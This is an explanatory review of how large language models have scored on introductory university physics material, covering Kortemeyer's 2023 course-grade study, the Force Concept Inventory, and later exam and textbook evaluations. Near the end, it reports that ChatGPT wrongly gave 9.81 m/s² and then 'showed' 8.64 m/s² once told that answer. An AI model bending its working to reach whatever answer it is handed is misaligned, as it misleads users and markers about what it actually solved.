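# How well large language models perform on university physics course material

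## The physics course, the concept test and the models that took them

Large language models are computer programs that generate text in reply to a written prompt. Since January 2023, physicists and education researchers have given them the homework, exams and concept tests of first-year university physics and marked the answers as they would a student's. Kortemeyer (2023), in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, gave ChatGPT the assessments from a real course and found that it would narrowly pass. About two months later, West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, found that GPT-4, a newer model, performed close to the level of an expert physicist on a test of basic mechanics. By 2025, the leading models scored near the top on course problems stated in words. These scores come from different kinds of test, and a model that does well on one kind can do badly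 on another.

### What the course asks of a student

Calculus-based introductory physics is the two-semester sequence that science and engineering students usually take in their first year. At Michigan State University, where Kortemeyer taught it, the first semester covers mechanics, including rotation, and begins thermodynamics. The second covers electricity and magnetism, with a little quantum physics and special relativity. The university's catalogue entry for the first half of such a sequence lists Newton's laws, momentum, energy conservation, oscillation, gravity and waves. Courses around the world have much the same coverage and difficulty, so Kortemeyer expects some of the results to apply to them too. Laboratory work was a separate course and was not part of the study.

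In a typical year exams counted for 70% of the grade, homework for 20%, and clicker questions and programming exercises for 5% each.

Students did their homework in an online system that gave each of them different numbers, so copying a neighbour's answer was useless. Most problems required a numerical answer, and a few required a formula. Students had several attempts at each problem and could talk to classmates, teaching assistants or the instructor between attempts.

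Clicker questions are short multiple-choice questions that students answer during the lecture, usually on a handheld device. The format owes much to the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) describes how students think in silence for about a minute, record an answer, spend another minute or two trying to convince a neighbour, and then answer again. Kortemeyer's course rewarded attendance and effort by giving 60% of the credit for a wrong answer.

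In the programming exercises, students wrote small simulations in VPython, a version of Python with three-dimensional graphics. One exercise had them simulate a negative charge released towards the gap between two fixed positive charges. In a correct simulation, the negative charge shoots through the gap, slows down and comes back.

Exams allowed no discussion and no second attempt. In earlier years, students filled in bubble sheets, so only their final choice counted. Later, instructors marked by hand, and a student who used the right method but made an arithmetic error could still earn most of the points. The marking method affects a language model's score as much as a student's.

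### Newton's laws, a truck and a car

The mechanics half of the course is based on Newton's three laws of motion. According to the first law, an object at rest stays at rest, and a moving object keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed, unless a net force acts on it. Under the second law, the net force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration, or F = ma. Under the third law, when one object pushes on another, the other pushes back just as hard in the opposite direction.

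Suppose a 3,000 kg truck hits a 1,000 kg car head-on, and at some instant the truck pushes on the car with a force of 60,000 newtons. By the third law the car pushes on the truck with 60,000 newtons too. Leaving aside friction with the road, the second law then gives each vehicle's acceleration:

- car: 60,000 N ÷ 1,000 kg = 60 m/s²
- truck: 60,000 N ÷ 3,000 kg = 20 m/s²

The forces on the car and the truck are equal, but the car's acceleration is three times the truck's, so the car fares worse. That ratio depends only on the masses, not on the size of the 60,000-newton force.

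After months of instruction, many students still believe that when a truck hits a car, the truck pushes harder on the car than the car pushes on the truck. In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) trace this belief to students seeing a collision as a struggle in which the bigger or more active object must exert the greater force. They found that this is one of the last misconceptions students give up.

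Another stubborn misconception is the impetus idea, which holds that a moving object carries a force that keeps it moving and gradually runs out. The name comes from physics before Galileo. Hestenes and colleagues compare the supposed impetus to petrol in a car's tank. When a ball is thrown straight up, a student with this idea thinks the hand's push travels with the ball and drains away until gravity takes over at the top. In Newtonian physics, the push ends when the ball leaves the hand, and gravity pulls the ball down throughout the flight, with a little resistance from the air. The impetus idea contradicts Newton's first law, because an object needs no force to keep moving at constant velocity. Students almost never use the word "impetus" and are more likely to call it "force". Some think it fades, some think it builds up slowly after a push, and some think an object recovers its original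 motion once a sideways push has stopped.

Even some graduate students have both misconceptions. Hestenes interviewed 16 first-year graduate students in physics and found that three did not understand the third law. Two of those three still held the impetus idea.

Researchers disagree about how coherent students' misconceptions are. Some see a misconception as a coherent belief that a person applies wherever it fits. Others hold that people have many small fragments of reasoning and that the details of a question affect which ones they use, a view called "knowledge in pieces". Yang, Wells and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses*, analysed answers from about 4,700 students to a mechanics test taken after teaching. They found that wrong answers to different questions clustered by shared misconception. They took this as support for the first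 view, but noted that the test was designed partly to detect misconceptions. The disagreement also matters for language models, because a model may give the same wrong answer as a student for a different reason.

### Solving problems and understanding concepts

Physics education research, the study of how people learn physics, starts from the observation that students can solve a course's standard problems without understanding the ideas behind them. Mazur demonstrated this on a midterm exam in the spring of 1991. One question asked, without any calculation, what happens in a simple electric circuit when someone closes a switch. Another tested the same concepts in the usual numerical form and required students to set up and solve two equations. On the conceptual question, 39% of the students did substantially worse than on the numerical one. Another 52% did about equally well on both, and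 only 9% did worse on the numerical question, although most physicists would call it harder. Some students got full marks on the numerical question and zero on the conceptual one. More than 40% of the class believed that closing the switch left the current through the battery unchanged, and many of them still solved the numerical problem correctly.

Mazur's explanation was that students had memorised recipes in which they recognise the type of problem, find the equation and put in the numbers. Hestenes and colleagues also suspected that exams favour this approach, because teachers learn to avoid the questions that most students get wrong, including most of the simple-looking qualitative ones.

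The same suspicion applies to a language model, perhaps with more reason, since it is trained to fit patterns in text. West examined whether ChatGPT's answers give the appearance of understanding, which a test can measure, and declined to ask whether the program understands physics.

### The Force Concept Inventory

Most of that measuring has used the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), which Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2017) describe in *Which mechanics research-based assessment should I use in my class?* as the most commonly used test of forces and motion. It is a concept inventory, a standardised multiple-choice test of ideas in which the wrong options, or distractors, usually correspond to common misconceptions. Hestenes and colleagues published the FCI in 1992 with 29 items. The 1995 revision now in use has 30, each with one correct answer and four distractors. The items cover the description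 of motion, Newton's three laws, how several forces add together, and kinds of force such as gravity and friction. They require no calculation and, as Yang and colleagues point out, leave out momentum and energy, so even a perfect score shows understanding of only part of one semester's material.

One item on the Force Concept Inventory asks how the forces compare when a large truck collides head-on with a small car. In one wrong option the truck exerts the greater force, and in another only the truck exerts a force. Hestenes and colleagues list both as signs of the belief that greater mass means greater force. In a third, neither vehicle exerts a force and the car gets smashed because it was in the way, which matches the belief that obstacles exert no force. Hestenes and Halloun (1995) explain in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory* that they took the wording of the wrong options from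 extensive interviews with students, so that each would seem reasonable to someone who had not yet learned the physics. A wrong answer is therefore informative, often more so than a right one.

Two thresholds recur in the literature, both from the 1995 article. A score of 60%, or 18 of 30, marks entry to Newtonian thinking, where a student has barely begun to use the concepts coherently. A score of 85%, or at least 26 of 30, marks mastery. The upper threshold is approximate, since the 1992 paper put the line for a Newtonian thinker at 80%. Hestenes and Halloun based the thresholds on students' test results, interviews, and the way FCI scores tracked other skills such as problem solving, and nobody calibrated them on software. Calling a model "Newtonian" because it scores 26 therefore assumes that its right answers are connected in the same way as a person's.

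Even for people, an FCI score is imperfect evidence of understanding. Random guessing gets 6 items (20%) right on average. Swackhamer interviewed 20 high-school students and found that they fairly often chose the correct option for a wrong reason, which is a false positive. Hestenes and colleagues concluded that a score below about 80% is best read as an upper bound on what the student understands. To limit the effect of false positives, the test covers each concept with several items in different settings, so Hestenes and Halloun insist on giving the whole test.

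Teachers mostly use the test to judge teaching, by giving it before and after a course. The usual measure is the normalised gain, the improvement divided by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (after − before) ÷ (100 − before)

In the 1992 paper, a regular class at Arizona State University improved from 52% to 63%, a normalised gain of 11 ÷ 48, or 23%. Hestenes and Halloun put the average gain under conventional teaching at close to 25% and regarded anything above 60% as large. A language model doesn't learn from taking the course, so researchers report a single score for it and compare that with students' scores. Madsen and colleagues count published FCI results for more than 50,000 students.

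The Force Concept Inventory (FCI) is less able to distinguish between students when most of them score highly. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (Persson, 2018) reports results from three calculus-based courses at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The physics students averaged 78% before teaching and 86% after, by which point half the items no longer separated strong students from weak ones. Similarly, once a model answers nearly every item correctly, the FCI cannot show whether a newer model is better.

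### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model is a neural network that computes these probabilities using billions of internal numbers, which are adjusted during training to fit patterns in an enormous body of writing. Polverini and Gregorcic (2024), in *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT*, compare the process to auto-complete in an e-mail program. They show how strongly it depends on context with an example in which GPT-3 continued "In physics, force is" with a definition from physics and "In law, force is" with a legal one.

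This procedure includes no check on whether a sentence is true. A model reproduces a textbook statement of Newton's third law correctly because the wording is so common, but it can make a false claim about a particular collision just as fluently.

A model with only this training tends to continue a question instead of answering it. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write sample conversations and rank alternative replies by quality, then trained the model further towards the replies they preferred. Polverini and Gregorcic describe GPT as the engine and ChatGPT as the vehicle. The distinction matters because ChatGPT has run on a succession of models. Using ChatGPT does not change the underlying model, so a model that has worked through a semester's homework starts the final exam with the same training it had in the first week, plus any text still in the current conversation.

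The same question can get different answers because the program does not always pick the most probable token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. For example, a model asked to answer the truck item with a single letter might give 70% probability to the correct option and 20% to "the truck exerts more force". If the program always picks the most likely token, the answer is correct every time and the model's uncertainty stays hidden. If it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the answer is correct in about seven out of ten new conversations. The effect compounds in longer replies because a random word choice early in the working affects everything after it.

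ChatGPT's answers vary partly because it generates them with some randomness, which users could not turn off when Polverini and Gregorcic wrote. They also vary with wording, and OpenAI warned in its launch announcement that the model might claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly after a slight rephrasing. Kortemeyer happened to see variation when one thermodynamics problem appeared, with different numbers, in both the homework and the final exam. ChatGPT solved the exam version in one attempt but failed the homework version despite several attempts and help. A single run through a test therefore gives only one of a range of possible scores, so careful studies ask each question many times in fresh conversations.

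### The models and their dates

A text-only model accepts only text, but many physics problems rely on diagrams. Of the 30 FCI items, 18 refer to a figure. Researchers who tested text-only models had to either replace each figure with a description in words, a step called transcription, or drop the question. A multimodal model also accepts images, so researchers can upload the page as a student would see it.

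Reasoning models generate one token after another, as other language models do, but their training leads them to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Some also use images in that working. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how o4-mini and the larger o3 can crop, enlarge and rotate an uploaded picture as they work. It also notes that the models still make basic mistakes of perception, and that separate attempts at the same problem can take different routes, some of which lead to a wrong result.

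Seven models recur in the studies.

| Model | Developer | Public release | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) | OpenAI | November 2022 | Text-only |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Text-only for its first users; image input came later |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | Multimodal |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | Multimodal, reasoning |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Multimodal, reasoning |
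| Gemini 3 | Google | November 2025 | Multimodal, reasoning |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | Multimodal, reasoning |

Stronger models have followed all of these, and OpenAI has since withdrawn o4-mini from ChatGPT. Developers also update models without renaming them, so a score needs the date of the test as well as the model's name. Polverini and Gregorcic warned that the prompts they gave GPT-4 in May 2023 might no longer produce similar answers by the time their article appeared.

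## Putting a model through a whole course and working out its grade

A course grade combines several kinds of work, each with its own rules about help and second chances, so grading a language model requires deciding how those rules apply to it. Kortemeyer did this for the Michigan State University course in January 2023, using the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 9 January, which ran on GPT-3.5. Kortemeyer used assessments from different years of the course in order to compare the results with earlier studies of its students. Most of the assessments were already in the online homework system, so Kortemeyer could paste their text into the chat window.

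### Attempts, hints and figures

On homework, ChatGPT had up to five attempts at each problem that asked for a number or a formula, and generally two at each of the few multiple-choice problems. Between attempts, Kortemeyer typed in hints like those a student would get from a classmate or teaching assistant. ChatGPT earned full credit for a correct answer within the limit and none otherwise. For the clicker questions, Kortemeyer replayed a lecture on momentum and allowed discussion only on questions the students had discussed. ChatGPT could also get help on the programming exercise. On the exam, it got no hints, and its first answer counted.

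This version of ChatGPT accepted only text, so Kortemeyer transcribed the figures as one would for a blind student. Where possible, the descriptions included irrelevant details, such as a starting position, so that ChatGPT still had to pick out the relevant facts. Transcription still turns a question about reading a graph into one about a written description, which Kortemeyer concedes is a substantial change. The study left out one multipart relativity problem because its diagram was too hard to describe.

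The score for a problem normally came from the first conversation about it. Kortemeyer started a new conversation only after entering a wrong prompt or when the site returned an error message, which happened in about one conversation in ten.

### Homework and the trouble with arithmetic

ChatGPT solved 55% of the 76 homework problems, or about 42 of them. The score varied widely by topic:

- thermodynamics: 68%
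- capacitance: 62%
- motion and friction: 48%
- special relativity: 36%

Kortemeyer attributed these differences mainly to the mathematics. ChatGPT had persistent trouble with square roots, which appear often in special relativity because time dilation and length contraction both depend on the factor √(1 − v²/c²).

ChatGPT made calculation errors in 25 of the 51 numerical problems. In one, it wrote an angle as the arctangent of 0.45/0.71 and gave its value as 18.43 degrees, when the correct value is about 32.4 degrees. Kortemeyer suggested that a language model may match patterns instead of evaluating the expression. The wrong answer fits that idea, since 18.43 degrees is the arctangent of 1/3, which may well be common in worked examples.

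ChatGPT also tended to put numbers into formulas too early, a habit that physics teachers call plug-and-chug. In a sample conversation, a car drives north for 3 hours and then east for 4 hours, always at 55 miles per hour, and ChatGPT is asked how long it would take to drive straight back. The speed cancels, so the answer is √(3² + 4²) = 5 hours. In the working that Kortemeyer prints, ChatGPT converted both legs to miles, squared and added them, and got 4.9 hours. Kortemeyer attributes the error to accumulated rounding, but ChatGPT added incorrectly, giving 165² + 220² as 72,725 instead of 75,625.

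Hints rarely rescued a problem once ChatGPT had made a mistake. One late-night conversation concerned a gas of single atoms expanding from 65 cubic metres as its pressure fell from 120 to 40 atmospheres. The formula is

V₂ = V₁ × (P₁/P₂)^(3/5) = 65 × 3^0.6 ≈ 126 m³

ChatGPT first used the wrong exponent and got 82 m³. After a correction, it wrote the right formula but still gave 82. When Kortemeyer told it that only the arithmetic was wrong, it changed the exponent and gave 113. After further corrections, it gave 191 and then 195, apologizing each time. Kortemeyer told it "You drive me nuts" and gave up.

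ChatGPT averaged only 1.88 attempts on the problems it solved, because when its first attempts failed, the later ones usually did too. Kortemeyer compares this with students who use up all their attempts on the same approach without asking what is wrong with it. The five-attempt rule therefore helped ChatGPT less than it would help a student who learns from feedback.

A revised version of the preprint reports anecdotal evidence that the instruction "explain each step separately and clearly" prevented some of the numerical errors. This is plausible, because a model that writes out its intermediate results doesn't have to produce the final number in one step. Anyone repeating the study would have to decide whether such an instruction is a fair way to word the question or gives the model extra help.

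### Clicker questions and a simulation

ChatGPT answered 10 of the 12 clicker questions correctly. Each wrong answer earned 60% credit, so its score was (10 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 12, or 93%.

Three of the 12 questions repeated earlier ones after the students had discussed them. ChatGPT got all three right the first time, so Kortemeyer used the discussion phase to try to talk it out of its answers. One question asked which cart exerts the stronger force when a moving cart hits one glued to the track. ChatGPT correctly answered that the forces are equal. Kortemeyer objected that a glued cart could exert an infinite force. ChatGPT kept the right answer but added a muddled remark about a collision at zero velocity, and Kortemeyer counted the reply as correct. Without the three repeats, ChatGPT's score is 7 of 9.

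Difficulty for students was a poor guide to difficulty for ChatGPT. Its two wrong answers came on questions that the students had found easy, and it was right on the two questions that had best separated strong students from weak ones. In both wrong answers, it set up the equations correctly but made a mistake in the last step, getting a sign wrong in one and dropping a factor of 2 in the other.

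The programming score comes from a simulation of a negative charge passing between two fixed positive ones. ChatGPT's first program added the starting velocity again at every time step, and its electric force pointed the wrong way. Kortemeyer pointed out both errors in a single comment and judged that the next version worked perfectly. After a third prompt, ChatGPT added a graph of the charge's position, which earned a 20% bonus and brought the score to 120%. None of the real students had done as well, although they could work together extensively.

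The corrected code printed in the preprint still contains a physics error. It multiplies the charges by the full displacement between them and divides by the square of the distance, so the force falls off as 1/r instead of the 1/r² that Coulomb's law requires. The charge still moves on screen as expected, so a marker who judged the program by watching it run would not notice the error.

### The final exam

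ChatGPT correctly answered 14 of the 30 questions (47%) on the first-semester final. Students had taken the exam as multiple choice, but Kortemeyer withheld the options from ChatGPT to rule out lucky guesses. This made the exam somewhat harder for the model, because students could tell they had made a mistake when their result matched none of the options.

Kortemeyer then read the working as an instructor marking by hand would. Five of the 16 wrong answers were wrong only because of arithmetic and would have earned substantial partial credit, but five of the 14 right answers rested on flawed reasoning and would have lost marks. The physics was therefore sound on 14 questions, which happened to equal the number of correct answers on this exam, so Kortemeyer's estimate for hand marking, between 46% and 50%, is close to the bubble-sheet score. A model with the same reasoning but better arithmetic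 would gain more under answer-only marking than under hand marking.

### Working out the grade

Kortemeyer combined the scores using the typical weights for the course.

| Component | What represented it | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 76 problems | 55% | 20% | 11.00 |
| Clicker questions | 12 questions from one lecture | 93% | 5% | 4.65 |
| Programming | One exercise | 120% | 5% | 6.00 |
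| Exams | One final, 30 questions | 47% | 70% | 32.90 |
| Total | | | 100% | 54.55 |

ChatGPT scored 54.55% overall, which is a 1.5 on Michigan State's 0.0 to 4.0 scale. That was enough for course credit, but students need an average of at least 2.0 to graduate. On exams alone, it would have received a 1.0 and barely earned credit.

Kortemeyer estimated that with correct arithmetic ChatGPT would have reached 60% and a grade of 2.0, but did not show the calculation. The estimate looks low, since correcting the five exam answers that were wrong because of arithmetic errors raises the exam score to 19 of 30 and the course total to about 66%, without counting any gain on homework.

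The same answers can earn a fail, a bare pass or a grade good enough for graduation, depending on how the course weights its components. ChatGPT averaged 72% on the parts of the course that allowed help and 47% on the exams, which did not, so shifting weight towards exams lowers the total. In a course that counts homework for 10% and exams for 90%, the total is 0.10 × 55 + 0.90 × 47 = 47.8%. That would probably have meant a 1.0 at Michigan State, and it is a fail in a course with a pass mark of 50%. If the other components kept their proportions, ChatGPT would have reached 60% once exams counted for less than about 48% of the grade.

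The generous rules for the small components matter much less. Without the programming bonus and the credit for wrong clicker answers, the total would still be about 53%.

### How firm the 1.5 is

The exam score made up 70% of the grade, and a single exam stood in for all the midterms and finals of two semesters. That exam came from the first semester, so it did not cover electricity, magnetism or modern physics. Each of its 30 questions was worth 2.3 percentage points of the course total. Three more correct answers would have given ChatGPT 61% and a 2.0, and three fewer would have given it about 47% and a 1.0. A test-taker with a 47% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would score at least three questions above or below their average about a third of the time. The grade is therefore better reported as between 1.0 and 2.0 than as 1.5.

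Most answers also came from a single run, so the grade depended partly on luck, as with the thermodynamics problem that ChatGPT solved on the exam but not as homework. Both versions of the preprint report the same scores, but the revision softens the verdict from "barely" to "narrowly" passing. *Teaching Physics in the Age of GPT*, a June 2023 interview with Kortemeyer in Optics and Photonics News, summarised the journal article in the same terms.

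Kortemeyer both wrote the hints and marked the work. The hints were always correct physics, which a student cannot count on from classmates, and on the programming exercise they amounted to an expert's diagnosis. A second marker who did not know which answers came from a machine would have strengthened the hand-marked exam estimate. These choices probably had little effect on the grade, because hints seldom led to a correct homework answer and the programming exercise counted for little. Kortemeyer fairly describes the method as "strictly empirical and arguably anecdotal".

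The study also lacks a class average on the same materials. It compares ChatGPT with real students only on some parts, such as the clicker questions, where ChatGPT beat most of them, but those students were meeting momentum for the first time. A later test at the University of Illinois did include a class average, but for a third-year engineering course on control systems, with about 115 pieces of graded work. The university's *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost* reports that ChatGPT finished with 82, while the class averaged 84.85. It earned an A on structured mathematical homework and 62 on open-ended questions. A student who relied on it entirely could pass with a B despite weak analysis throughout, which the course grade alone would not show.

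Kortemeyer's result was soon out of date. In the June interview, Kortemeyer estimated from some informal trials that GPT-4 would get a course grade "in the 80% range". *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (Kortemeyer, 2025) reports that by September 2025 GPT-5 was scoring 27 and 25 out of 30 on two of Kortemeyer's final exams.

### What a pass says about the course

The 2023 study describes three ways physics teachers might respond to a program that can pass their course. They could treat it as a new form of cheating and fight it with detection software. Kortemeyer expected this to become a fruitless arms race that might already be lost, since websites had offered worked solutions to almost every homework problem for years. Teachers could also return to a few supervised exams on paper. This would have removed most of ChatGPT's advantage, because its exam score was its weakest.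 But research on physics teaching favours frequent low-stakes assessment and spaced repetition, and few graduates will work alone without tools. Kortemeyer preferred the third response, which was to take the result as a "wake-up call" and ask what students need to understand to work with AI rather than simply accept its output.

In the interview with Optics and Photonics News, Kortemeyer worried that if a pattern-matching program can pass a physics course, perhaps such courses have been grading students on pattern matching too.

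That conclusion does not follow from ChatGPT's pass alone. A test can measure understanding in people even if a machine can pass it some other way, just as a calculator's perfect score would not make an arithmetic test useless for children. Better evidence for Kortemeyer's worry comes from Mazur, who had shown three decades earlier that some students could solve a numerical circuit problem while misunderstanding the circuit. ChatGPT's pass makes that complaint more vivid but adds little evidence that the course rewards following recipes.

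The pass bears more clearly on whether a grade still shows that the student did the work. In early 2023 the threat was modest, because a student who handed in homework done by ChatGPT would have got barely half of it right. With a model that solves nearly everything, the same student could get nearly all of it right.

Kortemeyer thought students still need to know Newton's laws and circuit laws from memory, or they cannot go on to advanced physics. One idea under discussion at ETH Zurich, where Kortemeyer had moved, was a long exam in two parts. Students would do the first part with pencil and paper and no calculator, then solve harder problems with AI and any other software they liked. Contact with other people would still be forbidden, and Kortemeyer considered it the harder thing to prevent, since a friend with a physics degree was then more reliable than a chatbot.

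Kortemeyer had used longer projects to assess skills that ordinary exams miss. To find out whether a full or an empty bottle is worse to be hit with in a bar fight, one group of students built a machine that swung bottles at a billiard ball on a spring and measured the acceleration. They found that the worst case was a bottle that does not break. Such projects take far longer than exams, and their grading is more subjective.

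Part of the 2023 argument has not held up. Kortemeyer thought that checking one's own work, for example by estimating sizes or considering extreme cases, was something AI "very likely will not be able to do". In the interview the example was a car that comes out at 4,000 miles per hour, which a person would question and the program would not. Two years later Kortemeyer gave GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, a problem about a woman standing on a scale in a rising lift. The scale reads

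N = (m ÷ M) × T

where m is the woman's mass, M the total mass hanging from the cable and T the tension in the cable. Gravity drops out, so the reading is 645 newtons on the Earth and the same on the Moon if the tension stays the same. Students who put in numbers straight away tend not to notice this. GPT-5 worked with symbols, pointed out that gravity cancels and checked its result by a second method.

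### Credit for unsupervised work

By 2025 Kortemeyer had moved from asking questions to proposing changes, chiefly that teachers stop giving credit for unsupervised online homework, quizzes and exams that ask only for a final or short answer. Part of the argument is that a ban on AI would be unfair, because teachers cannot enforce it and the students who obey it are at a disadvantage. Kortemeyer dismisses detection tools as "snake oil" and objects to cameras and keystroke loggers in students' homes as an invasion of privacy. The article instead recommends marking the reasoning, using paper and whiteboards, holding oral checks of three to five minutes, and giving more weight to laboratory work with real data. Students would have to disclose their use of AI and criticise what it produced.

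Kortemeyer recommends that students submit a short record of how they planned, solved and checked a problem. But GPT-5's answer to the lift problem already contained a derivation and a check, so a student could submit those without having done the thinking. Written reasoning is good evidence of a student's understanding only if someone watched the student write it or can ask about it afterwards.

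Other physics teachers start from the same premise. In May 2026 the European Physical Society's magazine, Europhysics News, devoted an issue to education and AI. Its guest editorial, *What's in a physics degree?* (2026), holds that teachers can no longer safely assume that students put any effort into work done in their own time. The contributors disagree more about what should replace such work, especially about exams.

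Sands and Henriegel (2026), in *Generative AI will change the way physics is taught and assessed*, argue against calls in Britain to return to timed, unseen exams. Both have long been involved in accrediting physics degrees, and they think timed exams test conceptual understanding poorly and widen inequality. They would rather make room for extensive problem solving in class, where a teacher can see students build and use a mental picture of a situation. They also want assessment to reward the process of solving a problem, so that students gain no advantage from using AI merely to get the answer. They admit that few people have worked out how to do this and that conversations between assessor and student are expensive.

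Yeadon (2026), in *When the Answer Is Free*, rates exams more highly, at least for security. Invigilated pen-and-paper exams keep AI out, but in Yeadon's scheme they test less deeply than laboratory analysis, whiteboard work or an oral exam. Homework used to be indirect evidence of understanding, because a student who kept getting problems right presumably understood them. Yeadon thinks a two- or three-minute conversation after a student hands in a problem sheet could restore some of that evidence. The student would explain one solution and respond to a new variation on it. Another proposal pairs two students. One can consult a chatbot but may not write the answer, and the other writes the answer but cannot see the chatbot, so the first has to explain the chatbot's output to the second.

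Kortemeyer believes that oral checks scale well in small-group classes, but Yeadon warns that laboratory work, orals and whiteboard sessions all require significant staff time. In a class of 300, oral checks of three minutes per student would take 15 hours for each problem sheet, plus any time lost between conversations. A department with many teaching assistants could manage that, but a single lecturer could not do it every week.

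AI might take over some of the marking and free staff for such conversations. *When AI gets an A* (Babayeva, Widenhorn and Kortemeyer, 2026) describes a system for handwritten exams in which a model proposes grades and a statistical check filters them. The system accepts only confident judgements that a step is correct and sends doubtful or negative ones to a person. When about half of the grades were assigned automatically, the scores matched those of teaching assistants with an R² of about 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When only a fifth were, the R² rose to about 0.96. Under the plan for the following semester, students could veto any grade they thought wrong, and a teaching assistant would make the final decision. Students have little reason to veto a mark that is too generous, so the check has to catch those errors. The paper reports an error rate below 2% among accepted "correct"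 judgements.

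## Setting and marking exam and textbook problems

Most researchers since Kortemeyer have left out the hints, clicker questions and course weights. They give a model problems from exams or a textbook and report the percentage it gets right. That percentage depends on the form of the questions, how much of each answer the marker reads, who the marker is, and how many times the model tries each problem.

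### Answer options, working and repeated runs

A list of answer options helps a test-taker who guesses. ChatGPT scored 47% on Kortemeyer's mechanics final in 2023 without seeing any options. If each question had offered five options and ChatGPT had guessed at random on the ones it could not solve, it would have gained a fifth of the remaining 53%, or just under 11 percentage points, for a total of about 58%.

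GPT-3.5 gained less from multiple-choice options than a student might. Yeadon and Hardy (2023), in *The Impact of AI in Physics Education*, found that it often arrived at an answer that was not listed, then either gave no answer or chose the closest option.

Marking the working instead of the final answer made little difference to ChatGPT's score on Kortemeyer's 2023 exam, but it can change the score much more on other problems. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) set a problem about a square loop of wire moving away from a long straight wire that carries a current. The model had to find the magnetic flux through the loop, the induced voltage, and the direction of the current in the loop. Almost every model they tested up to early 2025 did the calculations correctly but got the direction wrong, which lost one mark out of 11. That solution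 scores 91% from a marker who gives partial credit and zero from one who requires every part to be right.

Reading the whole solution can also lower a score. Donaldson and colleagues gave no marks when a model forced the correct final value out of flawed steps. On another question, the mark scheme required a statement that light is an electromagnetic wave, and models lost marks for relying on this without stating it.

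Researchers who run each problem several times must decide how to combine the results. Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, had OpenAI's o3-mini, a small text-only reasoning model, attempt 408 textbook problems five times each. They counted a problem as solved only if all five answers were right, and o3-mini solved 384, or 94%. If they had averaged the runs, each of the other 24 problems would have earned between zero and 0.8 points, and the same solutions would have scored between 94% and 99%.

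Bralin and Rebello marked one of those 24 problems as unsolved because of a single run, though they noted that the problem's wording might have caused the error. In the problem, air starts at a gauge pressure of 103.0 kilopascals, meaning that much above atmospheric pressure. It expands at constant temperature "to a pressure of 101.3 kPa" and then cools back to its original volume. In four runs, o3-mini took the second figure as the total pressure and found that the air did 5.6 kilojoules of work, which matches the answer key. In the fifth, it took the figure as another gauge pressure and got 1.8 joules.

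The choice of scoring rule matters far more for a less reliable model. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem on any one run, independently of the other runs. Its average score is 90%, but it solves only about 59% of the problems on all five runs. The average better predicts how often a student who asks once will get a correct answer, while requiring all five runs to be correct suits a teacher who wants to know which problems the model solves reliably.

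### Scores from the first two years

Yeadon and Hardy gave GPT-3.5 1,337 questions. It scored 83% on questions from GCSE exams, which English students take at about 16, 64% on A-level questions for 18-year-olds, and 37% on first-year university questions. The 609 university questions came from four textbooks, although the article describes all the questions as exam questions.

The drop at university level probably reflects the marking as well as harder physics. The school questions came with official mark schemes, while most of the university questions were marked only as right or wrong, and nearly all of them asked for a number. GPT-3.5 was bad at calculation, getting only 45% of 5,000 calculations exactly right in a separate test. Showing it worked examples first, or asking it to check its answer, made no significant difference to its overall score at any level.

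*Exploring Durham University Physics exams with Large Language Models* (Yeadon and Halliday, 2023) tested the models on 593 questions from 42 real exam papers. It used better-qualified markers, the academics who mark students' scripts at Durham. GPT-4 averaged 49% and GPT-3.5 averaged 39%, just below the usual British pass mark of 40%. GPT-4 got no marks on 30% of the questions.

The set-up probably lowered both models' scores. To stay within a limit on message length, Yeadon and Halliday sent each part of a question separately, so a model told to use its answer to part (a) could not see part (a) or that answer. The models did not see the figures either. The average is also weak evidence about performance in introductory physics, since only 22 of the 593 questions came from a first-year paper.

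Pimbblet and Morrell (2024), in *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, tested GPT-4 on the assessments of a three-year degree at the University of Hull between November 2023 and February 2024. Under a policy of "maximal intelligent cheating", they reworded questions, split them into steps, described diagrams in words and coached the model, but did not edit its output. They calculated that GPT-4 earned 65% overall, an upper second-class degree, which many graduate employers ask for. However, it could not have graduated because it failed the compulsory laboratory work and the oral examination on the final project.

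The first-year results, which are the most relevant to an introductory course, are much less impressive. In the module on mechanics and optics, GPT-4 got 89% for coursework and 36% in the exam. In electricity and magnetism, it got 85% and 89% on two Python tasks and 38% in the exam. It did far better in some later exams, including 87% in stellar structure. Pimbblet and Morrell thought that questions on such topics might vary less between universities and so be better covered in the training text. In mechanics, GPT-4 lost most of its marks on problems with several steps. If Pimbblet and Morrell could coax it into answering an early step correctly, it was more likely to get the later steps right.

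In June 2023, Kortemeyer informally estimated that GPT-4 would earn a course grade in the 80% range. Exams made up 70% of that course, so Hull's marks of about 37% for exams and 89% for everything else would give a total of roughly 53%. The Hull exams may well have been harder, and they were marked by Pimbblet and Morrell, not by the staff who had set them. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to rely on the estimate.

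Their coaching also shows that rewording a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one. In an early trial of ChatGPT, with a model older than GPT-4, they asked for the acceleration due to gravity on the International Space Station, 420 km above the Earth's surface. The answer is 8.64 m/s², from g = GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and r the distance from the Earth's centre. ChatGPT set out the correct working but then gave 9.81 m/s², the familiar value at the surface. When they asked it to "show" that the answer was 8.64, it did. Many exam questions use the "show that" form, and a model's success on them is weaker evidence that it could have found the answer alone.

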